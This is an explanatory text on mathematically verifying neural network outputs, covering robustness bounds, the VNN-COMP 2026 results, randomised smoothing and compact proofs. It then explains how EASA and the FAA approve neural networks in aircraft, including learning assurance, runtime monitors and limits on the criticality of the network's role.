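The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for standalone uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). Until the duties apply, an assessor who wants to examine the internals of a high-risk system will usually have to negotiate access with the provider.

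## Mathematical guarantees about a network's outputs

An assessor who has the weights of a runway detector can prove limits on the detector's output without knowing what any weight means. Similarly, anyone can show that 1,234 × 5,677 is even without doing the multiplication, because 1,234 is even. A network is a fixed formula, so the assessor can calculate limits on its output for a whole range of inputs at once. These limits hold for every input in the range, including those that random tests or searches would miss.

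### Local robustness

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. Suppose the detector correctly labels a photograph x₀, and let ε be the largest change allowed in any pixel value. If f(x) is the label that the detector gives to image x, it is locally robust at x₀ when:

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value i

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of possible images is 3³⁰⁷², which has more than 1,400 digits, so testing them all is impossible.

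Vidot and colleagues consider this kind of robustness central to certification because aircraft systems have to cope with noise and faulty sensors. They add that robustness demonstrates only part of the intended function.

To prove local robustness, the assessor shows that the right label's score stays above every other label's score throughout the range. The task is therefore to find the lowest value that some output can take.

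### Interval bounds

The simplest method carries a lower and an upper limit through the network. Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The function max(0, z) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Suppose the provider claims that y is always above 0.7 when x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. This gives y a lower bound of 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and an upper bound of 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. Since 0.6 is below 0.7, the calculation fails to prove the claim.

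Yet the claim is true. Both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The interval method's lower bound of 0.6 is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.9, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 1.1, and no single input can have both values.

The assessor can tighten the bounds by keeping x₁ and x₂ as symbols for as long as possible, so that x₁ cancels out. The assessor can also divide the range of x₁ into pieces and repeat the interval calculation on each. In this network the lower limit is 0.8 minus the width of the piece. Two pieces give exactly 0.7, which isn't enough, and three give about 0.73, which proves the claim. Dividing the range of x₂ would not raise the limit, so a good verification program has to choose carefully which ranges to split.

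A failed interval calculation is therefore not evidence of a fault. The overestimates can grow with every layer of a deep network. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this kind can make silly mistakes for this reason, but describes them as effective in practice.

### Exact methods

Given enough time, an exact method finds either a proof or a counterexample. It relies on each ReLU having only two states, passing its input through or outputting zero. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and finding its lowest value over a range of inputs is a standard problem.

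Suppose that x₂ now lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the claim is that y is above 1.55. The difference x₁ − x₂ can be anything from −0.3 to 0.3, so h₂ could be in either state. Intervals give a lower limit of 1.4 for y. A better approximation replaces the bent ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. On this range, max(0, z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.15, which gives:

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.15 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.15 ≥ 1.5

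That still falls short, so the assessor considers the two states separately. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = 2x₂, which is at least 1.6. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then y = x₁ + x₂, which is more than 1.8. Both exceed 1.55, so the claim holds.

Branch and bound automates this procedure. The program calculates bounds with a fast method, splits the problem wherever they are too loose for a proof, and repeats the calculation on each part until it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

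Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, by allowing some ReLU equations to be violated temporarily. It repairs them one at a time and treats a neuron's two states as separate cases only if the repairs keep failing.

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. There is good reason to think that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth on every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that encode logic puzzles as networks. Each puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c".

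With 1 for true and 0 for false, max(0, c − a − b) equals 1 when the condition "a or b or not c" is broken and 0 otherwise. A network can add up such values to count the broken conditions in a puzzle, and use more neurons to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. Proving that the count never reaches zero is then the same as proving that no choice of true and false values meets every condition. A program that quickly verified every network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

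Practical cases are often much easier than the worst case. Over a small range of inputs, many neurons stay in one state, so the program doesn't need to check both states. Four programs in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of the disguised puzzles, which had up to 100 variables each.

### Collision avoidance

The best-known early proofs concerned ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its 45 networks takes five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft. The network scores five possible instructions, such as a sharp left turn, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

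Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. An engineer can understand this claim and judge whether it matters. The property also covers a whole region of possible flight situations, whereas local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one example.

The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. By 2026, three programs could settle each of the 186 combinations of network and property within about two minutes. One of them, the French program PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45.

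The programs proved 139 of the claims and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample is also useful because it gives the provider an exact situation in which the network breaks the rule.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verification programs every year since 2020. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the networks and properties grew larger and more complex each year. In 2026, 13 programs took part, earning 10 points for each right answer and losing 150 for each wrong one.

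The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics chips. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108. A deliberately simple entry, which searched briefly for counterexamples and then calculated straight-line bounds without splitting, settled 46%.

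These are some of the winner's results:

| Task | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
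| Photographs in 200 categories | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The VGG-16 result is impressive for a network of that size, but it covers only 18 problems, some of which allowed just one pixel to change. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet 77 of their 200 problems remained undecided. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, multiply intermediate values by one another, so fixing the states of some neurons doesn't turn them into linear formulas. The transformers in the competition were heavily simplified, with two or three layers, and classified only about 60% of photographs correctly.

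The table doesn't show how robust typical networks are, because the designers of several tests removed the easy problems. For the vision transformers, they also removed photographs for which a standard attack found a counterexample.

Providers can train a network so that its bounds are tight, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that one network trained this way correctly classified 83.5% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. When each pixel value could change by up to 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% of the classifications were both correct and robust, and it could not decide 6.6% within 1,000 seconds each. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% were proved both correct and robust. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly, but without a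 guarantee.

### Mistakes in the verifier

Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The worst had 955 such results, many caused by a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the winner had one.

The competition's organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can reject a claimed proof only if another program finds a valid counterexample. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. Since the designers had already removed the photographs with easily found counterexamples, the organisers can't tell from the results whether ACT is a major advance or has an error in its bounds. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tests.

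"Proved" also meant different things for different programs. SobolBox tries many inputs and reports a proof if it finds no output that breaks the rule. Its developer calls such a result "high-confidence but unsound". Two other programs sometimes use conformal prediction, which gives only a probability. A certificate should therefore name the program and the method as well as the property.

In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want to require verifiers to write out their proofs so that others can check them. This would suit certification because an aviation authority that requires developers to qualify their tools could then concentrate on a small checking program instead of the large, frequently changing verifier.

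### Ideal numbers and computer numbers

Most verification methods treat the network as a formula over exact numbers, but computers round. Consider a network that adds a large number and subtracts it again:

y = max(0, x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

Suppose a network computes y = (x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000, with x between 1 and 3. In exact arithmetic y = x, so y is provably at least 1. But near 100 million, standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent only multiples of 8, so the computer rounds the sum to 100,000,000 and returns y = 0. The program therefore violates a bound that was correctly proved for the formula. Training is unlikely to produce such extreme numbers, but a dishonest provider could insert them deliberately.

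Small rounding differences matter when an output lies close to its limit. Before 2026, the organisers of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one program could get credit for breaking a property that another had correctly proved. Since then, a counterexample's input has had to meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it themselves with fixed software. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the program that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but its answer doesn't count against another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the most borderline cases still have no verdict that holds on every computer.

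The assessor can allow for rounding by proving a stricter claim, such as y > 0.701 instead of y > 0.7, if someone has shown that rounding can't change the output by more than 0.001. A verifier can also round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. PyRAT's developers say that its results allow for rounding when it runs on ordinary processors.

If the provider compresses the network to fit an aircraft's computer, a proof about the original no longer applies to the version in use. The competition's new format for writing properties can refer to two networks at once, so a provider could try to prove that the compressed network's outputs always stay within a stated margin of the original's.

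### Randomised smoothing

These methods all need the network's weights, but randomised smoothing needs only queries, which makes it practical for much larger networks. The assessor makes many copies of a photograph and adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier is a new system that returns the answer the original network gives most often on such copies.

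Suppose the original network answers "runway" on a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier will also answer "runway" for every image closer to the photograph than:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies, so it is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99. This two-class form of the result treats every answer other than "runway" as a single class.

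The guarantee works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily. Changing the photograph by a distance r can reduce the share of "runway" answers no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches R. This holds for any network design.

The assessor can't know p exactly and has to use a lower confidence bound. Suppose that all of 100,000 noisy copies get the answer "runway", and the assessor accepts a risk α of 0.001 that the bound is too high. As in the zero-failure rule for random tests, the bound solves pⁿ = α:

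p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

Φ⁻¹(p) is then about 3.81, so the radius can't exceed 3.81σ, however robust the classifier really is. Using a million copies would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ, which is 14% higher but takes ten times the computation.

More noise gives a larger radius but also obscures the picture. In the earlier gradient attack, changing each of a photograph's 150,528 values by 0.01 was enough to hide a runway. That is a distance of 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. To rule out such an attack with 100,000 copies, the assessor would need a σ of about 1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Hardly any network could find a runway under that much noise. With a more realistic σ of 0.25, the radius is at most 0.95. Spread evenly over the photograph, that is a change of 0.0025 to each value, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

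The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. If the aircraft runs the original detector on the clean photograph, its answer has no guarantee, because the detector could be right on all 100,000 noisy copies and wrong on the photograph itself. For the guarantee to apply, the provider has to install the smoothed version, which runs the network many times for every image. A thousand runs of a millisecond each would take a second. The vote could still be too close to settle on an answer, so the system also needs a safe way to decline to give one.

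Each calculation also applies to only one photograph. To draw conclusions about future landings, an assessor has to certify a random sample of photographs and report what share reached the required radius.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Local robustness concerns inputs close to a given one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used an explanation of how a model works to try to prove how accurate it is over all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

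Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its accuracy, but this quickly becomes impossible as the inputs get longer. The researchers studied the weights to find a shortcut. They found that the model's attention to a number increases by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up in the number's size, and that the model then copies the number that gets the most attention.

They turned this explanation into programs that calculate a minimum accuracy from a model's weights. They proved that each program's result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. A mistaken explanation can therefore make the guarantee weak, but not false. If the explanation doesn't cover part of the model's calculation, the program treats that part as lowering accuracy as much as it could.

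| Method | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the model's three internal paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation to skip more cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantee weakens quickly if computation is cut further. Gross and colleagues attribute this to small leftover effects that have no pattern they could describe, because the proof must allow for all of them combining in the worst possible way. These effects would have more chances to add up in a model with many layers.

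For average accuracy, a random test of 10,000 inputs is still the better choice, because it gives a much more precise figure than a proof that the accuracy exceeds 70%. Compact proofs instead give an assessor a way to check an explanation of the model's internals, since a better explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter calculation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this use of the method, regardless of how researchers arrived at the explanation, and cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

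### Checking a learning claim with less data

A test can show that a model is right 80% of the time, but not whether a better model was possible. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who claims to have collected plenty of good data and trained a good model. The buyer measures 80% accuracy. The task may be so unpredictable that no model could do better, or the seller may have done a poor job. The buyer could find out by training their own model, but then they would have little reason to pay the seller.

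Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked whether a buyer or assessor could check such a claim with less data than learning requires. The provider submits a rule h and claims that it is nearly the best of its kind:

error of h ≤ lowest error of any rule in the class + ε

The assessor has some labelled examples and can question the provider, who may lie. With high probability, the procedure must accept a good rule from an honest provider and reject a bad rule.

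For example, suppose a bank approves loans above some cutoff score, and the provider claims that every possible cutoff is wrong for at least 20% of applicants. As evidence, it identifies two groups, each containing 20% of all applicants. Everyone in group A repaid, while everyone in group B defaulted despite scoring higher than anyone in group A. A cutoff below group A's top score approves everyone in group B, and any other cutoff rejects everyone in group A. Either way, at least 20% of the decisions are wrong. The assessor only has to confirm the sizes of the two groups, which takes a modest number of records, without searching for the best cutoff.

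A single cutoff is easy to learn, so the saving is small, but it grows with more flexible rules. The number of examples needed for learning rises in proportion to d, the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is. In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja (2022) proves that an assessor needs at least on the order of √d examples, and gives a procedure that reaches this minimum for rules that output yes for numbers within certain ranges and no for all others. For d = 10,000, ignoring constants, the assessor needs 100 examples instead of the 10,000 needed for learning.

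Goldwasser and colleagues describe a class for which checking takes almost as many examples as learning, so the saving isn't available for every class. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds procedures for several classes of functions with yes-or-no inputs. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) connects the problem to testing whether data come from a stated source, but its simplified version gives an honest provider a full description of that source, while real providers have only samples. All of these classes are much simpler than a modern neural network.

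Such procedures, if extended to networks, could help an authority that requires providers to reduce errors as far as possible, but they wouldn't show that the best available rule is safe enough to use.

### Whether the proved property matters

A proof of robustness is useful only alongside evidence that the network's answers are right, because a detector that answers "runway" to every image is perfectly robust. Nobody can write down every image that should count as a runway, so researchers prove properties they can express in formulas, which may be quite different from what a pilot or passenger cares about.

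In one VNN-COMP test, a robot's camera moves slightly while the network identifies an object. The winner proved 93 of the 100 claims. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, and a robot that bumps into a table will move its camera much further.

Some researchers use a second network to describe more realistic changes. It turns a few meaningful numbers, such as an aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, into a camera image, which the tested network takes as input. The assessor can then prove a claim about a range of positions instead of a range of pixel values. In one such test, for a taxiing aircraft, nine programs settled all 60 problems. Such a proof covers only the images that the second network can produce, so it doesn't cover snow if that network never produces snowy images.

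The most convincing proofs concern small networks whose inputs are physical measurements. In a test on control systems with two to six measurements each, three programs settled all 12 problems, which covered every state within the stated limits. One property tested was that a system starting in a safe state never leaves the safe region. A proof of this still relies on equations for how the machine moves, which somebody has to check against the real machine.

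Verification of language systems is at a much earlier stage. In one competition test, a language model converts a sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the result. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The designers paraphrased each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all the paraphrases. The claim to be checked was that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winning entry proved 418 of these claims and refuted 662. The proofs don't cover the language model that produced the numbers. A new paraphrase could also fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it might not correspond to any real sentence.

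The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, while current language models have over a thousand times as many. Researchers have begun to work on larger models, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, on bounds for large GPT models. Even with faster verifiers, researchers would still have to find a way to state the property they want to prove. A proof could show that a particular word is unlikely to follow any of a defined set of prompts, but it would not rule out dangerous advice, which a model can phrase in many ways without using that word.

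## How aviation authorities approve a neural network

An aviation authority has to decide whether aircraft may use a neural network that detects runways, even though nobody can prove that the network will recognise every runway. EASA, the European regulator, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) are both still writing their rules, but both ask for several kinds of evidence and restrict what a network may be used for.

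### Learning assurance

In aviation, "development assurance" means planned work that gives confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a design. DO-178C applies this idea to software, but much of the evidence that standard requires is unavailable for a trained network. EASA extends the idea to machine learning under the name "learning assurance". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the applicant must show with adequate confidence that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope with new inputs and disturbances.

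EASA said in a 2021 draft, quoted in Aviation Today (2021), that assurance should shift towards the data and the learning process. It said the main challenge is to show that a model trained on a sample will perform well enough on data outside that sample. EASA aimed to open the "AI black box" as much as practicable, which would allow networks that nobody fully understands.

EASA sets out the detailed objectives in a series of concept papers. In the 2024 edition, EASA warned that the guidance was not definitive and that following it did not guarantee approval. But EASA can make the objectives binding on a particular project through a special condition, which adds requirements when the existing rules don't cover a novel design. It wrote one, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, in April 2022, after receiving a proposal to put a neural network in an aircraft system. This condition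 requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in the first concept paper.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. The left arm runs down from the aircraft's overall requirements to the detailed design, and the right arm runs back up through tests at each level. For machine learning, EASA adds a second V, which makes a W. In the first V, engineers start with the component's requirements and work through data and training to a verified model. In the second, they turn the model into software and hardware for the aircraft and test it there.

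For a runway detector, the first V starts with its requirements and a description of its operational design domain. The domain might cover paved runways in daylight, seen through one type of camera from up to five kilometres away. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, EASA treats the domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can check whether an input was within the conditions the developer declared, even though they can't trace the detector's answer to a written rule.

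Declaring a domain is useful but much weaker than tracing. The detector could always miss the runway at an airport well inside the declared domain. An assessor can use the domain to decide which cases the tests should cover and when a pilot should stop relying on the detector, but not to determine whether a given answer is right.

Developers can also describe the same domain in more or less detail. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) sets out a process for writing the description and applies it to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. The resulting description was more detailed than others published for the same use. A condition missing from a coarse description can easily be missing from the test data too, so an authority needs to examine the description before looking at test scores.

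The developer then sets requirements for the data, such as completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and checks that the data meets them. It divides the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set. It also keeps records that link each version of the model to the data and training run that produced it. If the detector starts missing wet runways, engineers can use these records to check whether the training images lacked wet runways or were mislabeled.

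According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA requires the developer to identify the hardware and software used for training, but to qualify them only if it wants credit for the claim that they reliably produce a safe model. EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the frozen model that will be used in flight. This avoids much of the difficulty of checking a training run, but approval then depends more on tests of the frozen model.

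Those tests must use independent data that reflect the conditions of use. EASA also asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the model could do on new inputs, which the MLEAP project found hard to provide for deep networks. In practice, applicants combine extensive testing with whatever theoretical analysis is feasible. To demonstrate robustness, they must show how the detector responds to small disturbances, such as camera noise, and to abnormal conditions. Formal verification can help with small disturbances, at least for networks of modest size.

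The second V begins when engineers prepare the model for the aircraft's computer. They may compress its weights or rewrite it for a different chip, and EASA requires them to document each change and show that it hasn't degraded the model's behaviour. Suppose the original and converted detectors disagree on 12 of 10,000 test images. The disagreements may be harmless if the 12 are scattered borderline cases, but they would be a serious fault if all 12 show the same airport.

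Under the draft industry standard, engineers have to establish this agreement by testing the model after integrating it into the wider system, because checking the software or hardware parts separately isn't enough. If the computer is later changed, they have to analyze which evidence still applies.

### When full insight is out of reach

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Operational explainability is for the people who use the system. For example, a pilot might need to know, in time to act, that glare has lowered the detector's confidence. Development explainability is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need technical detail about how the model produced its results. Applicants can choose a more interpretable design, extract approximate rules from the network or use heatmaps, although heatmaps can mislead in the same ways as saliency maps.

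EASA also expects the system to record data for safety monitoring and investigations. If the detector missed a runway, investigators would want the camera image, the detector's output and the exact version of the model. They could then repeat the calculation on the ground, which they can't do with a pilot's judgement.

None of this requires anyone to understand the whole network. The 2022 special condition lists the limits of human comprehension and the remaining risk in an "AI black box" among the challenges to address. Where full insight isn't possible, EASA expects the applicant to add other safety measures. For instance, the applicant could restrict the detector to daylight or require a second instrument to agree before the aircraft acts on the detector's output.

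### Monitors and fallbacks

Runtime assurance is a way to build such a measure into the aircraft. A simple monitor checks the network's inputs or outputs during flight and switches to a safe fallback if something looks wrong. Bezzecchi and colleagues list runtime monitors among the methods EASA is exploring as acceptable evidence.

Suppose the runway detector calculates the aircraft's position relative to the runway. A conventional program could compare this with the position calculated from satellite navigation and the runway's published coordinates. If the two positions differ by more than 200 metres, the program disconnects the detector and alerts the pilot to take over. Another check could reject images that are too dark for the declared domain. These checks take a few lines of code, so engineers can trace, review and test them under DO-178C.

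The benefit depends on how many of the detector's failures the monitor misses:

rate of undetected failures = rate of unsafe outputs × share of them that the monitor misses

If the detector gives an unsafe output once every 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of unsafe outputs, one gets through every 100,000 hours. If the monitor misses 30%, one gets through about every 3,300 hours.

An applicant could easily measure the 1% miss rate in testing and get the 30% rate in service. Engineers might test the monitor by adding random errors to the detector's output, and most of these would be large and easy to catch. The detector's real failures are not random. If it tends to mistake a taxiway for the runway, and the taxiway is 150 metres away, a monitor that allows a 200-metre difference will miss that failure every time. The applicant therefore needs to measure the share of the detector's actual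 failures that the monitor misses.

Measuring that share takes a lot of flight time. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of the detector's failures, the zero-failure rule requires 299 failures, all caught by the monitor. At one failure per 1,000 hours, collecting them would take about 299,000 hours of flight. Engineers could find failures faster by searching for them, but those might not be typical of failures in service.

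A monitor is therefore most convincing when its rule covers everything that would make an output dangerous. If the only danger is a recommended altitude above the aircraft's limit, a program that rejects all such altitudes will catch every case, as long as it works and has the right limit. But no short rule can determine whether an image shows a runway. Developers sometimes train a second network to flag unfamiliar inputs, though that network also needs assurance. Luettig and colleagues' second network failed to flag the unfamiliar green LED.

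The fallback can fail too, and an oversensitive monitor will call on it often:

total rate = undetected failures + (rate of switching × chance that the fallback fails)

Suppose the monitor switches to the fallback once in 100 hours, mostly because of false alarms. If the fallback fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, it adds one dangerous failure per million hours, a tenth of the one per 100,000 hours that the monitor misses. If it fails once in 100 uses, perhaps because a surprised pilot has only seconds to take over, it adds one per 10,000 hours. False alarms would then cause more dangerous failures than the monitor misses.

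The best-known system of this kind in service monitors a human pilot rather than a network. US Air Force F-16s have carried an automatic ground collision avoidance system since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving at least seven pilots in its first five years. The recovery doesn't depend on why the pilot failed to pull up, and the same principle could protect an aircraft from a network's mistakes. However, a count of rescues doesn't show what share of dangerous dives the system missed, so it can't be used in the formula above.

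Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA does not lower the assurance level of a machine learning component simply because it is part of a larger system, so applicants can't assume that the rest of the system justifies weaker evidence about the network.

### Limits on the network's role

The authorities also limit the harm that a network's failure could cause. EASA will initially accept machine learning components only at level C or below on DO-178C's scale, which rises from D to A. Level C covers failures with major effects, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload. Developers must also have trained the components by offline supervised learning. Offline means training ends before the component enters service, so the network that flies is the one the engineers tested.

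The joint committee's draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983, has the same limits. Developers must first analyse the hazards the function could cause, and they can't use the standard if the analysis assigns a level above C, or the equivalent for air traffic systems. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the cap as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute it to limited operating experience and the lack of accepted assurance techniques.

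A runway detector could be acceptable for one use and not for another, even with the same weights, test results and error rate. A missed runway may be a nuisance if the detector only draws an outline on a display while the pilot lands using established instruments, but it could kill everyone on board if the aircraft lands itself using only the detector.

The amount of testing required also supports a cap at level C. For large aircraft, authorities generally expect major failures to occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 flight hours without a failure, which 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would complete in less than two weeks. The same fleet would need 342 years to demonstrate the limit on catastrophic failures. At level C, testing can therefore provide a good part of the evidence that reading the design used to provide,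 although few applicants have 1,000 aircraft to test with.

EASA also classifies systems by how much of the decision they take over. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, gives four levels:

| AI level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | Sorting sensor data |
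| 1 | Helps a person perceive, analyse or decide | Suggesting a cruising altitude |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions under human oversight | Steering during taxiing while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Flying a cargo drone |

We added the examples for illustration. AI level and assurance level are separate scales because a system that only advises can still be dangerous if people act on bad advice.

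EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because operators can trust a system too much or too little. A pilot who checks a network's advice acts as a monitor. If the pilot accepts 30% of the dangerous recommendations, this check cuts the risk only about threefold. EASA therefore asks applicants to show that the human can do the job, with suitable training, alerts and ways to override the system.

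### Rules still in draft

In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot on ED-324/ARP6983 and aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee plans supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning for mid-2027. The first edition leaves out information security and human factors, so developers who follow it will still need other evidence on both.

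EASA began formal rulemaking on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the notice as the first half of a two-stage proposal, open for comment for three months. The framework is generic, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to adapt it to the rules for each part of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase of EASA's work running until 2027.

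The proposal covers AI levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, in the second of which a model looks for patterns in data without being given the right answers. The industry standard covers only supervised learning, so a developer who uses unsupervised learning could fall under EASA's rules without an agreed industry method for meeting them.

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge), and AI level 3, including operations with no human present. According to mefby, it also cautiously allows for ready-made models such as large language models, with strict limits on criticality.

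Certification normally considers what happens when a system fails and gives no credit for accidents it prevents. Under a proposal described in the same blog post, a developer who shows that a system makes flying safer overall could have the system's required assurance level reduced by one. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a fixed minimum, and an EASA board would decide each case.

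A good argument for this is that rejecting a detector because it can't meet level C would lead to more deaths if the detector would prevent ten accidents for each one it causes. But the estimate of ten comes from the same tests, simulations and trial operations whose reliability is in question. An applicant who overestimates the benefit would receive less scrutiny as a result. EASA could reduce this risk by counting only benefits that the applicant has measured in service.

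### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The FAA has worked through one real application in detail: Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which uses a compact neural network in place of a conventional algorithm to recommend a cruising altitude. Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a function of low criticality. It is at level D because it only makes recommendations, and a pilot always decides whether to follow them.

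Collins used the FAA's issue paper process, in which the agency and an applicant settle a question that the existing rules don't answer. Collins first submitted a white paper describing the network's architecture, intended use and operational design domain. The paper also described the data sets, how Collins had collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, including the tools and settings. It included test results to show that the trained model met its accuracy and reliability requirements and the criteria for an advisory function.

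The FAA and Collins then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper (SP06883WI-Q). The paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of aircraft equipment. The network was only one part of a larger piece of software, but this did not relax the usual assurance requirements.

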